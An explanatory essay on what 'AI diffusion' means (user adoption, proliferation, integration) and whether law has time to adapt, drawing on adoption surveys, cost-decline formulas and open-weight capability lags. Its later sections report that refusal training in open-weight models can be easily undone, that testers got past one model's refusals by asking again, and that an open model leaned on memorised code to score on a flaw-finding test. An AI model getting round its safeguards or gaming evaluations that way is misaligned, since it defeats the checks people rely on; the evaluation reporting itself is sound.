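# Three meanings of "AI diffusion" and the claim that law has time to adapt

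## What does it mean to say that law has time to adapt to AI?

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence through a society. The term often comes up in arguments about regulation, because a government can plan to legislate more slowly if it expects a technology to spread over decades rather than months. But writers on AI policy use "diffusion" for at least three processes: people and firms starting to use AI, a capability coming within reach of more actors, and organisations rebuilding their work around AI. A claim about the speed of one process may be false of another, so readers need to know which process is meant before they can assess the claim that law has time to adapt.

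### The pacing problem

The worry that law is too slow for technology is older than the current debate about AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem, which he said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) arises where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had set out the evidence in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Allenby and Herkert.

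Technologies such as computing and gene sequencing have improved exponentially, while the institutions that make law have, if anything, slowed down. A legislature can take up only a few of the issues before it in any session. It often acts after a crisis, and may then leave the subject alone for years or decades. Regulatory agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court, a burden that legal scholars call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and a single lawsuit can outlast several generations of a product. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its market power six years earlier, and the judges remarked that six years seemed an eternity in the computer industry.

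In his own chapter of the book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant identified two consequences: some problems fall under outdated rules, and others fall under no meaningful oversight. His textbook example of an outdated rule comes from air pollution. In 1990 Congress gave states heavier duties the further they were from meeting the national ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years, yet Congress tied the duties to the standard then in force. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the scale of duties stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed.

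Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people made with AI, are a clearer case of law arriving late. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017. On April 28, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Congress passed a federal ban on publishing such images without consent. The President signed it on May 19. The criminal prohibition took effect at once, but online platforms had a year to set up a process for removing an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The National Law Review called the Act "a late response". Publishing the images became a federal crime roughly eight years after the word "deepfake" appeared, and platforms' duty to remove them began roughly a year later.

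Victims had some legal protection in the meantime. All fifty states and the District of Columbia had some law on intimate images published without consent, but the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that many of those laws did not cover images made with software or AI. The federal bill passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate unanimously. Those votes suggest that, by the end at least, disagreement over the aim was a smaller obstacle than getting the subject onto the agenda and through the process, which is roughly what Marchant's account of legislatures would predict.

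The pacing problem concerns the speed of technology relative to law, so it matters which technological speed one measures. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared regulators with the pace at which developers improve AI. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he described the problem as one of a technology that affects society too quickly for governments to protect people. Kevin Frazier, writing in The Fulcrum a little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, measured how fast people adopt the technology, with faster adoption leaving Congress less time to act. Development, impact and adoption can happen at different speeds. For example, a laboratory may improve a system every month while hardly anyone outside uses it. An optimist can therefore accept that AI develops very fast and still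 deny that its effects will overtake the law.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended the normal-technology thesis since April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay "AI as Normal Technology." The thesis is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, and that its transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades.

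Many people hear in this thesis a reassurance about law. Written out in steps, the reassurance is the time-to-adapt argument:

1. AI affects society only as it diffuses.
2. AI diffuses slowly.
3. So the effects of AI on society arrive slowly.
4. Law can change at least as fast as those effects arrive.
5. So law has time to adapt to AI.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and each needs its own support. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for something close to steps 1 and 2. They hold that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so even a sudden jump in what models can do would affect society only gradually. The argument does not depend on the speed of progress in the laboratory, so the reply that models improve every few months does not by itself contradict any of the five steps.

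Step 4 is about lawmaking, so facts about AI can't establish it. It also compares two durations, so "slowly" in step 2 has to mean slowly compared with legislatures, agencies and courts, which can take decades to act. In 1958 the United States banned food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals might fail such a test at high enough doses, but Congress did not update the rule until 1996. Even if lawmakers can act in time, they may not. Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that some people in discussions he had joined fifteen years earlier insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

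The answer also depends on what counts as law. Marchant's own remedy is soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and guidelines that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Organisations can write or revise these far more quickly than Congress can pass a statute, so step 4 is easier to defend if they count as law. But enforcement is weaker. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. In the time-to-adapt argument, "law" is best read as binding rules and the authorities that apply them, because the slowness of that kind of law gave rise to the pacing problem.

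Step 5 is only the claim that lawmakers have time to wait. It is easy to confuse with the claim that they do better to wait, because they will know more later. The legal scholar Paul Ohm made the latter claim when he reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026. He drew from it the lesson that laws against the catastrophic harms of some future, far more general AI would be premature now, because legislators would aim them at the wrong targets. He added that this does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Either claim can be true without the other, since a legislature may have plenty of time and good reason to start early, or it may be badly informed about a harm that is already on its way.

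*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves, and that legal restraint protects the conditions of freedom and equal justice. On that view, it hardly matters how much time law has. Marchant grants that one function of law is to provide stability and that rules written too early can lock in an inferior technology. But he thinks these are exceptions, and that the general gap between law and technology does real damage. People who argue that law has time to adapt agree with Marchant that law should respond to technology, but disagree with him about how worried one should be.

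### Three readings of "diffuses"

The word "diffuses" appears in steps 1 and 2 and can have three meanings. To illustrate all three, suppose a developer trains a model that reads a program's code and reports security flaws. A defender can use the report to fix the program, and an attacker can use it to break in.

On the day the developer opens the model to the public, anyone with an internet connection can use it. *Availability* means that people can use a product or model, whether or not anybody does. A model can become available worldwide in an afternoon, but availability is not diffusion in any of the three senses. If no one visits the website, the model has not spread, even though everyone could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction when they write that adoption "is about software use, not availability". Even when a product is free, people need time to change their habits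 and learn what it is good for and where it goes wrong.

*User adoption* is the process in which people, teams or firms start to use an AI product. The usual measure is a share or count of users. If 300 of a country's 1,000 software companies use the flaw-finding model, adoption is 30 per cent. Ohm illustrates diffusion with a case of user adoption, in which a developer produces a new language model, someone builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then take up the tool en masse. A share of users is a fairly crude measure, since a company that tried the model once in March counts the same as one that runs it every night on everything its engineers write. *Intensity of use*, which is how long, how often and for which tasks adopters use AI, must be measured separately.

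*Proliferation* is the process in which a given capability comes within reach of more actors, including actors whom no provider can refuse. In the example, its extent is the number of actors who could run the flaw-finder at will. While the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can check who its customers are, block suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. A thief who copies the weights causes the same loss of control on a smaller scale, as does a rival laboratory that publishes an equally good model.

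Proliferation and availability are easy to confuse. Availability applies to a particular product, and the developer can usually end it by taking the website down. Proliferation concerns the capability wherever it exists, including in copies that other people already hold, which remain after the website is gone. A group that keeps a copy on its own machines but has never used it still counts towards proliferation, but not towards user adoption.

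*Integration* is the rebuilding of workflows, organisations, professional norms and rules around AI. A hospital, for example, runs patient records, scanners and infusion pumps on software from dozens of suppliers. Once it uses the model to check these systems, it may have a list of several thousand flaws, but the list alone doesn't protect anyone. Someone has to decide which flaws are urgent. The maker of a pump may have to supply and test the repair, and a ward may have to do without its equipment while technicians install it. Contracts have to specify who pays, and a government agency that inspects hospitals may have to change what it accepts as a reasonable delay. Integration has happened when the hospital does its security work in this new way. No single percentage measures this, although one could count the hospitals that have changed their repair schedules, contracts and staff duties.

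Any one of the three can advance quickly while the other two barely change. Suppose the developer builds the flaw-finder into a popular programming tool and keeps the weights to itself. Within six months most programmers have it open all day, so user adoption is fast. But the developer is still the only actor that can run it without permission, and hospitals still install repairs four times a year, because nobody there has the authority to take the records system down more often.

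Suppose the developer publishes the weights instead. Within a week, several thousand people have copies, including members of a few criminal groups, and nobody can recall the copies. Running the model takes expensive hardware and a specialist, so ordinary companies ignore it, and almost none of the businesses surveyed a year later use it. Proliferation was over within days, but after a year user adoption has barely begun and no hospital has changed anything.

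Integration can be fast with little diffusion in the other two senses, though this takes a more deliberate set-up. The developer might license the model only to public hospitals and a handful of agencies, and run it for them on its own guarded servers. A determined health ministry could then set new repair deadlines, retrain staff and renegotiate supplier contracts within a year. The users would be a very small share of the country's people and firms, and only the developer could run the model at will. Integration does depend partly on user adoption, since a hospital can hardly organise its work around a tool it never uses. But a hospital that has never used the model may still shorten its repair deadlines because its managers expect attackers to have one.

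The three processes are also measured in different units, so "slowly" has no common scale. Ten new users among a million firms would be too few to show up in an adoption survey, but if ten new actors could run the flaw-finder at will, where before only the developer could, proliferation would increase elevenfold, from one actor to eleven. Anyone who asserts step 2 has to say which quantity is growing slowly and mean the same quantity in step 1.

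## How fast are people and firms starting to use AI?

Of the three meanings of "diffusion", user adoption has the longest history and the most data. The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularised it in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which built on earlier research into how farmers adopted new varieties of corn. He described diffusion as a process in which members of a social system hear about an innovation through various channels and, over time, decide whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they adapted their framework from this theory.

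### The S-shaped curve

A graph of the share of people who have adopted a successful new product over time usually looks like a stretched-out S. The line rises slowly at first because few people have heard of the product and fewer trust it. It steepens as non-users see friends and competitors using the product. It flattens near the top because most of the remaining people either dislike the product or have no need for it. Rogers called the first 2.5 per cent of adopters innovators and the next 13.5 per cent early adopters.

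In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar who wanted to forecast sales of consumer durables, turned this story into an equation. Let F be the share of potential users who already use the product. In the Bass model, the chance that a non-user adopts now is

p + qF

The number p is the chance that someone adopts without any influence from other users, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The number q measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones. Only non-users can adopt, so the share of the whole market that adopts in a given period is (p + qF)(1 − F).

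In a market of 1,000 firms with p = 0.03 and q = 0.40 per year, nobody uses the product at the start, so each firm has a 3 per cent chance of adopting it and about 30 do in the first year. Once half the firms use it, the chance is 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 23 per cent, and about 115 of the remaining 500 adopt within a year. When 900 firms use it, the chance is 39 per cent, but only 100 non-users are left, so 39 adopt. Repeating the calculation year by year from zero shows about 7 per cent of firms using the product after two years, half after seven and 92 per cent after twelve.

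An observer in year two would call this slow, although p and q never change, so a low early figure is weak evidence that adoption will stay slow. A high early figure can also mislead. If p is larger than q, growth is fastest on the first day and then declines, because most adopters would have adopted without anyone's example.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) argues that existing models of how technologies spread can't adequately describe AI. These models assume that each technology spreads more or less independently, but AI spreads through many fields at once, and its users, firms and developers affect one another. The product also keeps changing. Someone who started using ChatGPT in 2022 now uses a very different system, whereas a refrigerator bought in 1969 stayed the same. The Bass model is more useful for interpreting early adoption figures than for forecasting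 the eventual level of AI adoption.

### Who counts as a user

An adoption rate depends on who counts as a user. The loosest test is whether someone has ever used the product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares its own survey with a Pew survey from February 2024, in which 23 per cent of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. Such a count includes people who tried it once and gave up. Other surveys measure use in the past month, in the past week or daily. Some cover only use at work, and some cover firms instead of individuals.

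The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming now survey Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts everyone who reports using generative AI, at work or elsewhere, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* counts employed people who use it for their jobs. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of employed people who used it for their jobs in the past week. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) counts anyone who had used an AI tool in the past month. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots* covered its finding on chatbots. Gallup's figure for daily use, from a poll of 23,717 employees, appears in Tech Newsday's *AI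 use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The two figures for employers come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

| Who counts as a user in the United States | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who used an AI tool in the past month | 64% | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Verasight |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | Second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
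| Adults who use AI chatbots | 49% | Feb 2026 | Windows Report |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for their jobs | 45% | Second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 13% | Feb 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
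| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | Dec 2025 | Allen |

The last two rows differ by 60 percentage points, and Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size. Large firms are the heaviest adopters, and those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be under 1 per cent measured by firms and 56 per cent measured by workers. People can therefore accurately cite the 18 per cent to argue that adoption is slow, or the 78 per cent to argue that it is not.

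The 18 per cent comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured adoption jumped from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent because firms could now report AI in marketing, administration and finance. A graph that joins the old series to the new one therefore shows a surge in adoption that did not happen. On the new wording, the figure was about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026.

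Several early papers treated the low Census figures as evidence that AI was diffusing slowly among firms. The St. Louis Fed economists think the old question largely explains those figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts AI use for any business purpose, and the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose averages five times the share that use it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34 per cent of firms would have been using AI in early 2025. Only half that share reported using it when the Census Bureau asked its new question later that year. The new question may still miss a good deal of use, since Census supplements that name particular technologies and business functions show higher rates, or the European ratio may not hold for American firms. Either way, the old series is weak evidence that adoption was slow.

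### How much do adopters use it?

Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into early adoption, which researchers measure with surveys, then intensity of use, and then adaptation, which they measure with economic indicators. Both the slides and his essay with Kapoor rely on the same contrast from the first survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

In August 2024, Bick and colleagues found that 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among employed people, 28 per cent used it at work and 10.6 per cent did so every workday. The researchers also asked how often and how intensively people used it at work, and estimated from the answers that it assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all US work hours. They assumed that it made the assisted work 25 per cent more productive, the median result of five randomised studies. On that assumption, labour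 productivity would rise by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. The researchers warned that results from small studies might not hold across the economy.

According to newer figures from The FRED Blog, generative AI assisted 6.3 per cent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. Workers reported that it saved them 2.2 per cent of their hours, up from 1.6 per cent. These figures are approximate because they rely on people's own estimates of their time. In the current series by Bick and colleagues, the share of people using generative AI rose every quarter, from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That series starts higher than the 39.4 per cent first published for August 2024, so comparing the first published figure with the latest one would exaggerate the growth.

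Most of the extra hours seem to come from more people using AI. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 per cent in 2024 to 39.2 per cent in 2026. If these users work about as long as everyone else, AI assisted roughly 15 per cent of a weekly user's working hours in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2026, a small change for two years in which models improved and users gained practice.

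The same team asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they use AI for. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that recent adopters may use it more as they learn.

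What people use AI for also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, many of them for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The diagnosis figure is more useful than the overall figure for judging the risk of medical errors.

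ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about three and a half years later 62 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI. The federal ban on sexual deepfakes took roughly eight years. The premise that AI diffuses slowly therefore looks false by legislative standards if diffusion is measured by users. It is easier to defend if the measure is hours, since AI assists with about one work hour in sixteen. But hours are a poor guide to some risks, because a person with a free account can make a fake image in minutes.

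### The first 100 million users

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading of the claims about rapid adoption. Their first objection in AI as Normal Technology is to the apps chosen for comparison. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until people's friends join, while a chatbot is useful to its first user. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Apps without these obstacles, such as Pokémon Go and Threads, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, but Threads turned out to be something of a disappointment.

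Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the chart covers only two months. Two months of publicity bring in curious people who will try anything new, which in the Bass model is evidence of a high p but says little about q. They write that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the hard part of diffusion.

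The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is ChatGPT's later growth. By September 2026 it had a reported 1.2 billion weekly users, six times the 200 million they cite. That is roughly one doubling a year, about the pace they took as a sign that growth had slowed sharply. The early count is usually given as monthly users and the recent one as weekly users, so the true growth is probably larger. ChatGPT did grow far more slowly after its launch, as they say, but it kept gaining new users after the curious had tried it.

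The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, makes a better comparison than the one in the chart. It measures each technology from its first mass-market product: ChatGPT in November 2022, the IBM PC in August 1981 and the commercial internet in April 1995. Generative AI reached 39.5 per cent of working-age adults within two years. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the PC 20 per cent after three. At work, generative AI and the PC were about level in this version, but generative AI was ahead in the version that *Management Science* published in 2026.

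In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. They think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC on some measures. This is a fair objection to claims about how much people rely on AI, but a weaker one to claims about how many people use it, because low cost is one reason so many do. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation for AI's "unprecedented adoption speed" in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They say that AI runs on devices and networks people already have, and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in that description, but the independent surveys support the claim about users, and the chart adds very little to them.

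### New capabilities for existing users

Because ChatGPT already has a large user base, OpenAI can make a new capability available to more than a billion people on the same day. In the 1990s, someone who wanted to use the internet at home first had to buy a computer and a connection. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in AI as Normal Technology that people put this off until prices fell, and in the meantime learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. They think immediate availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because users constantly have to decide whether to try something new.

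Their example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The models had been available almost immediately, but most users either did not know about them or saw no reason to select them. Even so, 1 per cent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people.

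The figure dates from before August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically chose a model for each question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. The rise happened because OpenAI had started choosing the model for users, not because they had learned to pick the right one from a menu. Use can lag availability by years when people have to discover a capability and change their habits, but a provider can remove most of that delay with a single update that turns the capability on by default.

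## How fast do new AI capabilities come within reach of many actors?

User surveys can't show how many people could get hold of a dangerous capability. Researchers who study misuse often use "diffusion" to mean proliferation.

### Diffusion as proliferation

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, Ben Cottier defined diffusion as the spread of artifacts, such as trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights, among different actors. On this definition, a model diffuses when another organisation builds or obtains it, even if the public never uses it. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

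The number of actors depends on whether one counts those who could build a model like GPT-3 or those who could run one. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, for two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with academics or a state body. But by late 2022 he thought hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run one independently, because Meta and others had provided access to model weights.

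*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes capabilities as diffusing when training becomes cheap enough for more actors to reproduce them. The US government used the word similarly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS said its aim was "responsible diffusion".

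The rule controlled who could obtain the means to build and run advanced AI. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) lists a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, changes to a programme for approving data centres, and new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. None of these limited how many people could use a chatbot. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a replacement.

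The controls on weights applied to closed models, so they did not stop a developer from publishing a model for anyone to download. The Next Web reported in August 2026 (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that the White House's later voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, has the same gap. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation policy in general, but someone who agrees with them may still want to know how fast proliferation happens.

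### How a capability spreads

An actor can gain a new capability by training its own model. Cottier distinguishes replication, in which a developer rebuilds an existing model with the same design, from incremental research, in which a developer makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result. Incremental research was the main route to a GPT-3-like model until May 2022. The biggest obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size. DeepMind and Google had the computing and the people but seem to have lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its imitators, so a developer can help its rivals just by showing that something works.

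When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training one themselves. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

Someone can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights, so a provider can make copying harder by closing suspicious accounts. The copy may do well on the kinds of problem the answers covered and badly on others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does much worse than leading American models at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The Decoder's *Kimi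 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) raises distillation as a possible reason.

Theft could be the fastest route, since a thief who copies the weights gets the developer's exact model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models. How soon a theft happens depends on the developer's security, so past trends in prices or research are little help in predicting it.

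Falling prices matter for running models as well as for training them. In 2022, Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words in a day with BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, would cost $240 in computing. The same amount of text cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's paid service. A paid service also brings a capability within reach of people who could never train a model, but only on the provider's terms.

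### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a capability can spread while the leading developers stay ahead. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computing, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. A training algorithm turns that computing into performance, p, so

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_a describes how efficient the algorithm is. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so the same investment yields more performance each year.

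This has two results. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance over time. A large company that keeps spending the same amount will therefore have a better model by the time a smaller company can match its old one.

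Suppose a large company is the first to train the flaw-finding model from the earlier example. A few years later a medium-sized company can afford to train one like it, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has a much better model. Leading developers have also increased their advantage by raising their spending faster than others. They lose that advantage only if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did with reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s.

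The performance effect gives defenders some help, because the best-funded developers can offer them stronger tools than most attackers have. But a hospital that has not repaired last year's flaws can still be attacked by someone using last year's tools for finding them, however good the newest tools are. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that a better model is not enough for defence.

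How long the access effect takes can be worked out with a short formula. Let C be the cost of training a model when it first appears, and let the cost fall by a factor r each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford the model when that cost equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

years. If the model first cost $100 million and the actor has $1 million, C/B is 100. The wait is 4.2 years if costs fall threefold each year and 2.6 years if they fall sixfold. An actor with only $10,000 would have to wait 8.4 years at the slower rate.

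Historical figures are closer to the slower rate, and all are below a sixfold annual fall. Pilz and colleagues cite a company's claim that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price after two years, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Cottier estimates that the final training runs cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, which implies a factor of about 2.7 a year. The image classifier's cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

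The formula probably makes training look easier than it is. Cottier estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, including failed runs and preliminary experiments. That is three and a half times the cost of the final run. If an actor needs four times the final run's cost, the wait grows by 1.3 years at r = 3. The actor also needs experienced staff, who do not become cheaper at the same rate as computing.

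An open-weight release can make this calculation irrelevant. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At r = 3, an actor with $1 million could not train an equivalent until spring 2027. But in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run a better model than GPT-4 without paying to train one.

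### The open-weight lag

Since then, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a matter of months. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's capability index, AISI's cyber tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), and a furniture-assembly test summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026).

| Capability | Open-weight lag | Period or models | Source |
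|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | 6 to 10 months | Open models from January to September 2025 | AISI |
| Cyber | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI |
| Cyber | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 | Barry |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

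Even the longest of these lags is shorter than the year that Congress gave platforms to set up a removal process for sexual deepfakes.

Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. On average, the best open-weight model had caught up with the best models of any kind from four months earlier.

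Epoch's test is generous because it can count an open model as level with a closed model that scored higher. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, so Kimi K2.6 can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

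Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best models, so a company may have a capability for months before the measured lag begins.

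AISI tested models' cyber capabilities on 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. In a 32-step attack on one network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this longer lag because it has only a few simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

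AISI had few problems with the open models' safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. AISI did not try to adapt the open models to the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not establish that a model could break into a well-defended company.

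AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits on its own, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, an early test of whether open models could catch up, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI but remained far behind the leading American models.

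Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had restricted access to its own model, so it had an interest in presenting the open model as dangerous. Barry later estimated a somewhat longer lag of six to seven months. Both estimates could be right, since a model may be able to build the same kinds of exploit as a stronger one but succeed less often.

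### Do equal scores mean equal capability?

Two models can get the same test score for different reasons. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving an early clue and sometimes by confirming what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but it can't do this with a private program it has never seen. Irregular had already found closed models using remembered code in the same way, so the finding casts doubt on both kinds of model's scores and doesn't by itself show that the open-weight lag is longer.

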